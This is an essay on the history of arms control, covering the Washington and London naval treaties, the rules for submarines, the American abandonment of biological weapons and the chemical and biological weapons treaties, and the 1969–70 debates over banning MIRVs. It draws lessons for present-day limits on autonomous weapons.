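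Some writers doubt that the treaty overcame much resistance. Bruce Berkowitz, in *Calculated Risks* (1987), called it possibly "irrelevant", because domestic politics would have prevented heavy spending anyway. Maurer replies that attempts at a naval agreement in 1919 had failed, that Britain had decided to build, and that most experts expected a treaty to let the Americans finish their programme. Budgets would probably have slowed the race without a treaty, but three governments seem unlikely to have separately scrapped so many half-built ships. The treaty is therefore evidence against the idea that integration makes every limit unattainable, though it did not require any navy to give up battleships or plan for a different kind of war.

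### Cruisers, carriers and the end of the ceilings

Hughes had also proposed limits on smaller ships. They would have allowed Britain and the United States 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers and 90,000 tons of submarines each, and Japan 270,000 and 54,000 tons. The conference did not adopt them, partly because France, having accepted a small battle fleet, refused limits on anything smaller. The treaty restricted individual cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not restrict their number, and navies began building cruisers of the maximum size. Japan also built large submarines to wear down an American fleet crossing the Pacific.

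The treaty limited total aircraft carrier tonnage to 135,000 each for Britain and the United States, well above the 80,000 that Hughes had suggested. It also let navies convert two hulls that were due to be scrapped into carriers. The United States converted the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan the *Akagi* and *Kaga*. The two Japanese carriers launched aircraft against Pearl Harbor in 1941. Limiting the established weapon thus aided the development of its successor. Maurer points out that the competition in smaller ships was still much cheaper than the battleship race it replaced.

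Naval officers had more influence at the later conferences, and the countries were slower to agree. A meeting in Geneva in 1927 broke up because Britain wanted more cruisers than the United States would accept. In London in 1930, politicians took charge again. They extended the battleship holiday and set ceilings for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. They also reduced the number of battleships to 15 each for Britain and the United States and 9 for Japan (Naval Gazing, 2019).

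The Japanese navy had gone to London demanding 70% of American strength in smaller warships overall, 70% in heavy cruisers, and 78,000 tons of submarines. Its codebreakers read the secret telegrams that Japan's civilian delegates sent home. Japan got just under 70% overall, but only 60% in heavy cruisers and 52,700 tons of submarines. The Americans also promised to delay three of their heavy cruisers. Prime Minister Hamaguchi accepted the terms, with the emperor's encouragement, although they fell short of the navy's demands. A few months later an assassin shot him, and he died of the wound.

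Kato Tomosaburo resembled the respected senior officers in Stephen Rosen's account of military change, but he died in 1923, before he had time to create careers for younger men who agreed with him. The cuts that followed the treaty had given junior officers a personal grievance. The naval academy's entering class of 1922 was less than a fifth the size of the previous one, and three of the young officers involved in the assassination of the prime minister in May 1932 came from the classes most affected by the cuts. Kato Kanji gathered a following in the naval staff, and after 1933 a navy minister from his camp forced out many of the admirals who had supported the treaties. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice required to leave the Washington treaty. It walked out of another conference in January 1936, and the ceilings lapsed at the end of that year. Britain, France and the United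 States agreed new limits among themselves, but these did not survive the outbreak of war in 1939.

The Japanese navy's attachment to the 70% ratio outlasted two defeats and helped to end the system, which suggests that a government can overrule an entrenched service without changing the service's views. But this attachment was probably not the main reason the system ended. After Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, its ambitions in China were hard to reconcile with any agreement that kept the Pacific peaceful. Goldman (1994), in *Sunken Treaties*, argues that arms control can regulate a military balance and may also help to restructure relations between powers. The 1922 treaty fits this view, since it accompanied agreements on China and the end of Britain's alliance with Japan, and it collapsed along with those agreements. Robert Gordon Kaufman's *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990)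 belongs to a more sceptical group of studies, which May describes as warning against agreements that rely on public opinion to restrain the other side as it restrains one's own. In Japan after 1931, the public and the young officers pushed against restraint.

### Rules for submarines

Under the traditional law of naval war, a warship could fire without warning on an enemy warship but not on a merchant ship. It had to stop the merchant ship and search it for contraband, and could sink it only after providing for the crew's safety. A cruiser could do all this, but a submarine had to surface, where the merchant ship could destroy it with a single gun or by ramming, and it had no room for prisoners.

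German submarines mostly kept to these rules in the first months of the First World War. But Britain had begun arming merchant ships in 1913, and it told their captains to treat any approaching submarine as hostile. In February 1915 Germany announced that it would sink merchant ships around the British Isles without warning. The United States proposed that neither side use submarines against merchant ships except to stop and search them. Germany agreed but Britain refused, as Scharre and Lamberth recount. Germany then alternated between attack and restraint until it abandoned restraint in January 1917.

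At Washington in 1922 Britain proposed abolishing the submarine, but France and others objected. The American delegate Elihu Root instead proposed requiring submarines to follow the same procedure as surface ships when dealing with merchant ships, and to let a merchant ship go if they could not. The American delegation received 400,000 letters and telegrams in favour of restraints on submarines and 4,000 in favour of leaving them unrestricted, according to figures from the lawyer W. Hays Parks that Watts cites. But delegates saw at once that the rules were impractical, and they worried about which vessels counted as merchant ships. The treaty could not take effect without France, which refused to ratify it.

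Britain again proposed abolishing submarines at the London conference of 1930. This time the United States supported the proposal, but other states, above all Japan, did not. The conference instead wrote Root's procedure into the new naval treaty. In 1936, with the treaty about to expire, the powers restated the rule in a separate document, the Procès-Verbal. It forbade a warship or submarine to sink a merchant ship "without having first placed passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety". The only exceptions were for ships that persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. Japan signed it, although it was abandoning the limits on naval strength, and Germany joined later that year.

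On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, Hitler ordered German submarines to obey the rule. Britain again armed its merchant ships, and even unarmed ones could now report a submarine's position by radio, in effect acting as scouts for the Royal Navy. Within weeks Germany allowed attacks without warning on ships that used their radios when stopped, on ships sailing without lights near Britain, and on those it recognised as hostile. Other navies followed. A few hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US Navy ordered its forces to "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare".

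After the war, the international tribunal at Nuremberg found that Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines and later its whole navy, had broken the rules of 1936. But it did not base his ten-year prison sentence on these breaches, citing a British order of May 1940 to sink all ships on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, and Admiral Chester Nimitz's statement that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare from its first day in the war. States have not concluded a treaty specifically on submarine warfare since, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Silent Service*.

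### Why the rules failed

Parks, whose argument Watts summarises, thinks the rules were bound to fail because submarines were so effective. He sees the rules as a substitute for the ban that Britain could not get, and as an attempt to change the balance of naval power, presented as a humanitarian measure. A submarine that had to surface and give warning would be nearly useless against trade. American officials knew this. In 1915, after a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* and killed more than a thousand people, their government told Germany that it was "practically impossible" for submarines to attack commerce lawfully. In 1922, Root proposed that submarines be allowed to attack commerce only if they did so lawfully.

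Another possible explanation for the failure of the submarine rules is that they came a generation too late, after submarines had become entrenched in naval doctrine. Submarines were a marginal weapon when Russia first suggested banning them in 1899, but by 1939 every major navy had officers, bases and plans for them.

But the navies that broke the rules were not always those with the most settled plans for sinking merchant ships. The Treaty of Versailles had forbidden Germany to have submarines, and Germany began openly rebuilding its force only in 1935. Officers such as Dönitz remembered the earlier campaign, but Germany had no large submarine organisation with a long-established routine to protect. American submariners had trained mainly to attack warships. Joel Holwitt's *"Execute against Japan"* (2009) traces the decision for unrestricted warfare to planning in the last months before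 Pearl Harbor. The US Navy therefore changed its doctrine in order to break the rule. Japan had built submarines into its plans more firmly than most navies had, but to attack the American battle fleet. During the war it made much less effort than Germany or the United States to cut off enemy trade.

This favours Parks over the argument from doctrine. Entrenchment does help explain why the Japanese navy resisted abolition and the 52,700-ton ceiling, since both would have interfered with its plan for wearing down an approaching fleet. Parks's explanation also needs qualifying, because the rules left submarines free to attack warships and so did not make them useless everywhere. The rules mattered most to a country like Germany, which had few other ways of hurting Britain at sea, while Britain could blockade Germany with surface ships.

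### Ceilings and rules of conduct

The same imbalance had existed with battleships, but negotiators could adjust a ceiling to allow for it. Japan accepted a lower number in exchange for a freeze on American bases. Root's rule left no room for a similar trade, since a crew was either in safety or not. In 1930 Japan rejected the abolition of submarines but agreed to a ceiling that would reduce their number. That ceiling applied only from the end of 1936, when the treaty itself expired, so it is better evidence that Japan would sign a limit than that it would have complied with one.

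Cheating was also easier to detect with battleships than with submarines. A battleship took about three years to build, in a yard that foreign attachés and newspapers could watch, so a rival had time to respond before the extra ship could fight. Governments could falsify a ship's tonnage more easily than the number of ships, and several Japanese and Italian cruisers were well over the 10,000-ton limit, but a battleship was difficult to hide. A submarine captain could break the rules in minutes, with no witnesses nearby except the people he was attacking. The other government might learn of it from survivors, but they often could not say whether their own ship had used its radio or tried to ram.

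A submarine captain who surfaced to warn a merchant ship risked his whole crew, whereas obeying a ceiling on battleships put no sailor in immediate danger. The captain's safety depended on how the merchant ship behaved, which the rules did little to control. Militaries would likewise have to follow proposed rules on human control of autonomous weapons during combat, when doing so may cause delays or deaths.

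The comparison is somewhat unfair to the submarine rules, which had to hold in wartime, when the ceilings could lapse. The Washington treaty allowed a country to suspend most of its obligations if it was fighting for its security at sea. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states could have agreed to use submarines only against warships. Captains would have found that rule much easier to follow than Root's procedure, but Germany would have had to give up its best means of attacking British trade.

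## Chemical and biological weapons

States first promised not to use poison gas in 1899, before armies had much of it. In a declaration at The Hague, they agreed not to fire projectiles whose sole object was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". Watts finds it surprising that they acted so early. The United States did not join because it was unsure what gas would do and whether armies would need it.

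States made this promise early, but it did not hold in the First World War. In April 1915 German troops released chlorine from cylinders near Ypres, in Belgium, and their government could argue that a cylinder was not a projectile. Both sides later fired gas shells. Watts cites estimates that they fired as many as 66 million, containing over 124,000 tons of chemicals, and that gas affected more than a million soldiers. He also mentions a more favorable reading, in which the declaration helped restrain both sides at first. If so, it delayed lethal gas by about eight months.

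The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas and "bacteriological methods of warfare" in war, but states could still make and store both. France reserved the right to disregard the protocol against any enemy that had not joined it or broke it first, and other major powers made similar reservations. In effect they promised only not to use gas first, and they had a reason to keep arsenals for retaliation.

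The American Senate did not approve the protocol until 1974. In the 1920s the Army's Chemical Warfare Service, a small branch that Army leaders had tried to dissolve after the war, campaigned against it, along with veterans' groups and chemical companies. The Service's success counts against any theory that only deeply integrated weapons have effective defenders.

In the Second World War the main European armies held large stocks of gas but did not use them in battle. Japan used gas repeatedly in China, which could not retaliate in kind, but hardly at all against Western armies, so fear of retaliation probably did much to restrain Japan. Frederic Brown argues in *Chemical Warfare* (1968) that armies also held back because they had never properly assimilated gas. It was awkward to move and store, few officers had made careers in it, and commanders seldom asked for it. Policy mattered too.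 In 1945 American forces could have gassed Japanese troops in the tunnels of Iwo Jima with little fear of retaliation, but President Roosevelt had ruled out using gas first.

### The American germ programme in 1969

The United States began to develop biological weapons during the Second World War. By 1969 it had standardised several agents, including some that killed and others that made people ill for days. But the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), a secret report for the National Security Council, listed only eight aircraft spray devices for spreading them. Engineers had designed a biological warhead for the Sergeant missile, but the Army had not produced it in quantity. The programme cost $36.4 million a year, of which $29.4 million went on research. The agents also decayed, and the Pentagon had stopped replacing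 them that August, so the stocks would shrink.

Germ weapons had nevertheless entered some war plans. The services had field manuals on their use, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff included them in their planning. *Building the Bio-Bombs*, a book review in the Texas Observer, describes a backup plan for invading Cuba in 1962 in which aircraft would first have sprayed the island with supposedly non-lethal germs. Mauroni (2014), in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, argues that both superpowers had the infrastructure, delivery systems, training and political will to use chemical and biological weapons, but this seems too strong for American germ weapons in 1969. A force with eight sprayers could have carried out a raid but hardly a large campaign, and no major American war plan would have failed without germ weapons.

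### Nixon's review

The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review of chemical and biological policy in April 1969 because he expected criticism. There had been accidents in testing and storage, and the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam had drawn protests at home and abroad. Morton Halperin, who later wrote about the "essence" of armed services, was then on the National Security Council staff and supported the request. Wampler (2001), in *The September 11th Sourcebooks*, also credits the biologist Matthew Meselson, who had been a colleague of the national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, at Harvard. Meselson sent Kissinger papers arguing that germ weapons were risky and of little use.

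In a top secret summary that October, the National Security Council staff agreed that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". A disease takes days to appear, so a government might need weeks to discover an attack, strike back and see the enemy fall ill. In an all-out nuclear war, biological weapons would add little. The staff also found that every agency except the Joint Chiefs favoured keeping only defensive research.

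General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, put the military case to President Nixon on 18 November. He argued that the programme was cheap and that nobody could verify what the Soviet Union had. The germ plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could start production in 30 days, but if the government closed it, reopening would take two or three years. This argument rests on how long a closure would take to reverse, and it would apply to almost any facility. Wheeler did not press it very hard. In the minutes, which Mauroni reprints, he conceded, "We don't feel as strongly about BW as about CW" (biological and chemical warfare), and said that a minimal programme of defensive research would do.

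Defense Secretary Laird wanted to renounce germ weapons altogether, in part to protect chemical weapons, which the armed forces valued more. He told the meeting that people who opposed biological warfare went on to oppose chemical warfare too, and that the United States was "on the verge of losing" its chemical capability. Three weeks later he asked his colleagues to stop using the abbreviation CBW because it lumped the two together.

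On 25 November 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and do only defensive research. In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. The stocks to be destroyed included over 200 pounds of anthrax. In 1975 a Senate committee uncovered a small collection that the Central Intelligence Agency had secretly kept, including 100 grams of anthrax.

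Jonathan Tucker, who wrote *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), a study of the decision, suggests in *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology) that Nixon was sending poor countries a misleading message. American field trials had shown that germs could kill on a huge scale, and Nixon wanted other governments to think germ weapons weren't worth the effort. This may explain the publicity. But officials gave the same low opinion in documents they never expected foreigners to read, so they probably believed it. The trials don't contradict that opinion, because a weapon that can kill many people may still be of little use to an army that needs results at a particular time and place.

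### A treaty without inspectors

Britain proposed a treaty against biological weapons in July 1969. The Soviet Union at first insisted that the treaty also cover chemical weapons, but dropped this condition in 1971, and states signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. It forbids developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors, and a member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

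American officials knew of this weakness. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group had warned that the United States could not detect violations with its own intelligence alone, and that accepting one unverifiable treaty would make others harder to refuse. But the group also observed in its report that the treaty would not make a country less safe if that country had already limited itself to research. The Americans demanded little verification because the treaty required them to give up little.

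The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. In about 1973 it set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical concern but did secret weapons work for the military. Biopreparat and the defence ministry's laboratories eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, describes the programme in *Biohazard* (1999). One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could reportedly have made 300 tons of anthrax in ten months if war came. In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax into the air and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted its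 existence in 1992.

Part of the motive may have been Soviet officials' suspicion, reported by Wampler, that the United States had never given up its germ weapons. A retired American general had said in 1964 that spraying brucellosis bacteria over the Soviet Union could stop an invasion of Western Europe, and American defensive research continued, partly in secret. Inspectors might have settled the question, but only if both governments had let them into their most secret laboratories.

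There is still little documentation of how Soviet commanders meant to use the weapons, and it is doubtful that their army depended on them. But the programme had supporters in laboratories, factories and ministries whose work would end if anyone enforced the treaty. In *Pathogens as Weapons*, Koblentz (2003) argues that the extreme secrecy around such programmes makes it harder for civilian leaders to control them. Secrecy also means that few people know enough about the budget to criticise it. A weapons programme can therefore become entrenched in a research establishment before soldiers have much to do with the weapon.

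Members of the Biological Weapons Convention later tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. It doubted that inspections would catch violators and feared they would reveal too much about American defensive research and companies' trade secrets.

### Gas in the Cold War

The American chemical weapons program was much larger than the biological one. In 1969 the United States had about 30,000 tons of chemical agent. Of this, 13,000 tons were mustard, a blistering agent from the First World War, and most of the rest was nerve agent. American military doctrine included uses for chemical weapons in every kind of conflict, from counterinsurgency to general war. On paper, they appeared to be deeply integrated into the American military.

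The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group estimated that a division fighting with gas would need about eight tons of chemical munitions a day. If NATO's divisions had shared the American stock in Europe, each would have had about five tons in total. The United States was not producing lethal agents, and restarting its nerve agent plants would have taken nine months to a year. Its troops were poorly protected against gas, and its allies' troops were even less protected. The National Security Council staff remarked that the stocks were large enough "to arouse criticism" but too small to be effective.

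Nixon kept the chemical weapons for retaliation, on the advice of Laird and the Joint Chiefs. In February 1971, more than a year later, the NSC Under Secretaries Committee was still requesting a study of what an adequate deterrent would require, in its *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Program* (1971). If the military had built its plans around gas, it would have had at least a rough answer. Meanwhile, Congress had restricted the transport and open-air testing of lethal agents, as the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970) records.

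Laird wanted to destroy the obsolete mustard agent, but the Joint Chiefs objected because this would remove about 40% of the lethal chemical artillery capability before a replacement was ready. Kissinger recommended destroying it in stages. The Chiefs' objection fits a rather mild form of switching costs, since they were asking for a delay.

Soviet forces appear to have taken chemical weapons more seriously. American intelligence had good indications that, in a general nuclear war, about a third of the warheads for Soviet ground-launched tactical missiles and rockets would be chemical. Soviet troops trained in protective clothing, and most new warships had some means of washing off contamination. But American agencies disagreed about the size of the Soviet chemical stockpile, and the State Department thought the evidence too thin even to call it large.

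In January 1973 the American Army announced that it would abolish the Chemical Corps, the successor of the Chemical Warfare Service, and it closed the corps's school. The decision suggests that the Army did not expect to win with chemical weapons. After the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours that October, American experts examined captured Soviet-made vehicles and found them well equipped for fighting in contaminated areas. This evidence of the enemy's preparations persuaded the Army to keep the corps, which it rebuilt from 1976.

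### The fight over binary weapons

The Pentagon preferred to replace the old stock with binary munitions. These hold two less dangerous chemicals in separate compartments, and the chemicals mix to form nerve agent only after firing. Soldiers could store the components apart, and private companies could make them, so the new weapons would avoid many of the accidents and protests that the old stock had caused.

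Congress refused for years to pay for production. Opponents doubted that the weapons worked, particularly the air-dropped Bigeye bomb, and pointed out that European governments did not want them on their soil. The Reagan administration argued that the Soviet Union had kept building while the United States had stopped, and that without a credible American arsenal Moscow would have no reason to negotiate. In 1983 Vice President George H. W. Bush twice broke a tie in the Senate in favour of production, but the House of Representatives still blocked it. Congress agreed to fund production in 1985, with conditions, and production began in December 1987.

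The law that allowed binary weapons also ordered the Army to destroy the old stockpile. The United States had therefore decided to get rid of most of its chemical weapons several years before it signed a treaty, which fits Péczeli's argument about decisions already made. The treaty mainly took away the binary weapons meant to replace the old stockpile. Bush, by then president, stopped production in 1990 and agreed with Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, that both countries would make deep cuts. In 1991 he said that the United States would not use chemical weapons even in retaliation once a global ban was in force.

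Reagan's officials could argue that the Soviet Union became more willing to negotiate once it faced new American binary chemical weapons, which would support the view that deployment gives states something to trade. The timing allows this, but Gorbachev had announced an end to Soviet production in April 1987, before the American factory opened, and he was making concessions on many other weapons.

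### The ban and the destruction

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993. It bans developing, producing, stockpiling and using chemical weapons, and drops the old exception for retaliation. Members must declare their stocks and destroy them under the supervision of inspectors, who also visit civilian chemical plants. Any member may demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, although the host can cover equipment unrelated to the complaint. Watts credits the easing of the Cold War with making such inspections acceptable. Inspections were also easier to accept because an inspector at a disposal plant learned little about how the rest of a country's army would fight.

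Eight states declared chemical weapons stocks under the Chemical Weapons Convention, totalling 72,304 tonnes. Russia had almost 40,000 tonnes and finished destroying them in 2017. The United States had nearly 28,000 and finished in July 2023, sixteen years after the treaty's original deadline. The delays had less to do with military resistance than with money, technical problems and local opposition to incinerators. Disposal cost the United States tens of billions of dollars, so even a very high cost does not always stop a government from destroying its weapons.

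Some members cheated. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. Its forces later used sarin again, as well as chlorine. Britain accused Russia of using a Novichok nerve agent against the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018, and another Novichok agent poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. In 2024 the United States accused Russian troops of using the choking agent chloropicrin in Ukraine. Scharre and Lamberth still count the chemical and biological bans among the most successful arms control agreements. This is fair for the chemical ban, since no major army has resumed preparing for gas warfare on the old scale, but generous for the biological ban, which the Soviet Union violated for most of the ban's first twenty years.

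### Low value or shallow integration?

A military can have a large stockpile of weapons without integrating them deeply, because the stockpile's size reflects only past purchases. In 1969, the American military had integrated gas only shallowly, and germ weapons even less, judging by training, supplies within reach, officers' careers and war plans.

This could explain why the United States gave them up, but so could their low military value. Gas depends on the weather, and troops with masks and suits can survive it. The attacker's own troops may have to wear them too, and studies that Watts cites found that soldiers made 17 to 23% more mental errors after seven hours in protective clothing in the heat. Gas is much more useful against unprotected people. Iraq made it part of its offensives against Iran in the 1980s, and gave up its arsenal only after it lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security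 Council ordered it to disarm. Since Iraq both valued gas and had integrated it, its case fits either explanation.

The Soviet chemical arsenal offers a better test. If the intelligence of 1969 was roughly right, gas had a substantial place in Soviet plans, and a theory that attributes disarmament to shallow integration would predict that Moscow would keep it. Russia gave it up despite this integration, after the Warsaw Pact had dissolved and the war for which Soviet planners had wanted the gas was no longer likely, so much of its value had gone. That loss of value may not fully explain the decision, because the Soviet Union had also collapsed, and Russia was short of money and wanted good relations with the West.

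The United States kept tear gas even though it had much less of an establishment behind it than nerve gas. American troops had used it in Vietnam only since 1965, and the Pentagon bought it from commercial suppliers, whereas nerve gas had dedicated plants and depots. But commanders found tear gas useful for clearing bunkers and protecting helicopters. The proposed chemical budget for 1970 included $57 million for tear gas and its delivery weapons, and nothing to buy lethal agents. At the November meeting Laird defended tear gas because it reduced casualties, and the attorney general wanted it for the police. Nixon then asked the Senate to approve the Geneva Protocol on the understanding that it did not cover tear gas or herbicides, and the dispute over this helped delay approval for five years. The 1993 convention forbids tear gas as a method of warfare, but the United States still claims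 exceptions, for instance when an enemy uses civilians as a screen.

Both comparisons suggest that military value was the stronger influence. Shallow integration was not enough by itself to make a state give up a weapon. It did not stop the Chemical Warfare Service from helping to defeat the protocol in the 1920s, and the Soviet germ programme grew for years although no army is known to have relied on it. The two explanations are also not independent, because low military value can cause shallow integration. American generals told presidents that they needed gas as a deterrent, but they mostly chose to spend money and careers on other things.

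## Missiles with several warheads

A multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV) allows one ballistic missile to attack several targets. After the main engines burn out, a small manoeuvring stage called a bus releases a warhead, changes course and releases the next. The warheads can land hundreds of kilometres apart. Some earlier missiles carried several warheads, but these fell in a cluster around a single target.

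In 1969, neither superpower had deployed MIRVs, and officials in Washington argued over whether to seek a ban before either did. They never made an offer the Soviet Union was likely to accept, and by the 1980s both countries had thousands of MIRV warheads. Henry Kissinger, who helped prevent a ban as President Nixon's national security adviser, later said he wished he had thought harder about it. This case most resembles what campaigners against autonomous weapons fear, out of the historical cases.

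### The arithmetic of a first strike

Suppose two rivals each have 100 missiles in silos. A missile works 90% of the time, and a warhead that arrives destroys its target silo 70% of the time, so each warhead has a 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% chance of success. A missile with one warhead then destroys 0.63 enemy missiles on average, so the attacker uses up its own missiles faster than it destroys its rival's. A missile with three warheads destroys 3 × 0.63 = 1.89 on average. If a missile carries n warheads, each with a chance q of success, it destroys nq enemy missiles on average. The attacker destroys more missiles than it uses once nq exceeds 1, which with three warheads only requires q to exceed one third.

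An attacker with MIRVs also has enough warheads to send two, from different missiles, against every silo. The chance that both fail is 0.37 × 0.37, or about 14%.

| | One warhead per missile | Three warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles the attacker fires | 100 | 67 |
| Warheads sent against each silo | 1 | 2 |
| Enemy missiles destroyed | 63 | 86 |
| Attacker's remaining warheads | 0 | 99 |
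| Victim's remaining warheads | 37 | 41 |

With MIRVs, an attacker that starts with the same number of warheads as its victim finishes with more than twice as many. The victim can foresee this, so in a crisis it has a reason to fire first, or to launch as soon as its radars show an attack, even though the warning may be false.

The example leaves out submarines, and Potter (1977), in *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World*, thought the usual alarm was exaggerated because of them. Missiles at sea are hard to find, so putting extra warheads on them helps a country retaliate without exposing those warheads to a first strike. By 1969 submarine missiles made up almost 30% of America's long-range missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union had more to fear, because about three quarters of its force were land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Potter still favoured a ban on MIRVs in silos,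 partly because each side would otherwise spend heavily replacing missiles it no longer considered safe.

### Why the Pentagon wanted MIRVs

Ted Greenwood's *Making the MIRV* (1975) describes an American programme that different parts of the Pentagon supported for different reasons. Air Force planners wanted to hit more military targets, including missile silos. The Navy wanted warheads that could get past Soviet defences. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, was holding the Air Force to 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and MIRVs let him argue that it could cover more targets without buying more missiles. The planned size of the force therefore depended partly on MIRVs before anyone had tested one.

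According to *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016), President Johnson authorised the MIRV programme in January 1965. The following year the Soviet Union began building a missile defence system around Moscow, which strengthened the case for MIRVs because a few interceptors could not stop many warheads. But by early 1967 McNamara and the State Department opposed the programme because they expected the Soviet Union to copy it. State Department experts proposed a ban on testing new strategic weapons, which would have included MIRVs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that a ban would need inspectors on Soviet soil, although there was evidence that satellites could detect the tests.

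Most proposals focused on flight tests because deployed MIRVs were hard to detect. Herbert Scoville, a former CIA official whom Potter quotes, told senators that a missile with several warheads could look exactly like one with a single warhead. Inspectors would have to open the missile's nose or X-ray it at close range, at short notice. He doubted that the Soviet Union would accept such inspections, or that the United States would accept them in return. Flight tests were much easier to observe, but a ban on them would be useful only if it came before both sides had finished testing.

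The United States first tested a MIRV on 16 August 1968. The Johnson administration was preparing for the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Its instructions deliberately left room for a MIRV ban without mentioning one, because it expected the military to object. Raymond Garthoff, who worked on the preparations, believed Johnson would have proposed banning both MIRVs and missile defences. A few days after the test, Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia, and Johnson lost his chance to open the talks.

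### Who opposed a ban

When Nixon took office in January 1969, the testing programme was still at an early stage. By June the Air Force had made only seven test flights of Minuteman missiles with MIRVs, and 21 more were due over the next year. In April Senator Edward Brooke urged Nixon to propose that both sides halt testing immediately. Gerard Smith, who headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and was to lead the American delegation, went further. His plan, "Stop Where We Are", would have frozen the number of ICBM launchers and banned MIRVs and missile defences. Smith warned colleagues that if an agreement left some weapons unrestricted, the arms race would shift to them.

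The Joint Chiefs rejected any ban. The State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting* from that July record a Pentagon official saying that the two options that included a ban were "not acceptable to the JCS under any conditions". The Chiefs argued that a halt would require trusting an unpredictable enemy. In the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, complained that the Soviet Union could deploy MIRVs secretly and the United States could not. When Smith asked whether American intelligence would see the test firings, General Wheeler answered that the Soviets could test on shorter-range missiles.

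Soviet tests made the question of a test ban more urgent. *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to President Nixon* reported that in April 1969 the Soviet Union had fired an SS-9, its largest missile, into the Pacific with three re-entry vehicles while the crew of an American destroyer watched. If the vehicles were independently targetable, it might already be too late for a ban. The State Department thought there was still time. Laird accepted in June that a ban was in the American interest, but by September he opposed it, arguing that the United States could not reliably monitor Soviet missile defences.

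Nixon and Kissinger had a simpler objection. They did not want to give up a technology in which the United States was ahead while the Soviet Union was adding hundreds of missiles a year. Nixon also thought character and power mattered more than treaties. In October 1969 he told Kissinger that MIRVs were the one issue on which he really wanted to "hold the line".

These discussions were private, so they should be better evidence than speeches. Officials argued about Soviet cheating and American advantage and hardly mentioned switching costs. Nobody argued that the Air Force had retrained its crews or could not return to single warheads. The Chiefs may have had unrecorded organisational motives, but the recorded case against a ban would have been much the same for any promising new missile.

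The demand for inspectors looks partly tactical. At the July meeting, Smith asked how much secret weapons design the United States would have to reveal under what he called a "screwdriver" approach to inspection. John McCloy, who was about to chair the president's advisory committee on arms control, recalled that an earlier study had found Washington reluctant to open its own sites. Because the Soviet Union always refused inspections, the United States never had to decide whether to accept them, and the Americans "picked up some kudos without having to be put on the spot". Coe and Vaynman's argument that inspections reveal too much therefore applied to both countries.

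### The offers of 1970

Neither delegation brought up MIRVs at the preliminary talks in Helsinki in November and December 1969. Nixon had forbidden the Americans to do so. Smith suspected that the Soviets were waiting for American public opinion to force the issue.

In March 1970, with formal talks about to begin in Vienna, the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 49* called for four detailed negotiating options, one of which banned MIRVs. That month Ronald Spiers, a State Department official, argued for a ban in *Preferred Limitations in SALT* (Spiers, 1970). He explained that the American lead would not last, because the Soviet SS-9 could lift about seven times as much as a Minuteman and so might eventually carry many more warheads. He cited projections of over 7,000 American warheads by 1976 and up to 4,600 Soviet ones by the end of the decade, including 3,300 able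 to destroy hardened targets. But he also saw that Moscow might refuse a test ban, because the United States had already tested enough to deploy a MIRV that could penetrate Soviet defences, and a halt would keep the Soviet Union behind.

On 9 April the Senate voted 72 to 6 for Brooke's resolution, which called on both countries to suspend the deployment of offensive and defensive strategic weapons. The administration then made an offer in Vienna that included a ban on MIRV testing and deployment, but not production, and required on-site inspection. The Soviet counter-offer banned production and deployment but not testing, and had no inspections. The American version would have let the United States keep making a weapon it had largely tested, while preventing the Soviet Union from developing one. Soviet engineers could have caught up under the Soviet version, but neither side could have confirmed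 that the other had stopped production.

Kieninger concludes that Kissinger designed the American offer to satisfy Congress and to be refused by the Soviets. Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) agrees, and lists further conditions, including inspections of Soviet anti-aircraft missiles and the dismantling of early warning radars. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, recalled Kissinger joking that the Soviets were clever to suggest banning something only the Americans had. The Soviet offer was no more likely to succeed, but there is less evidence about what the Soviets intended.

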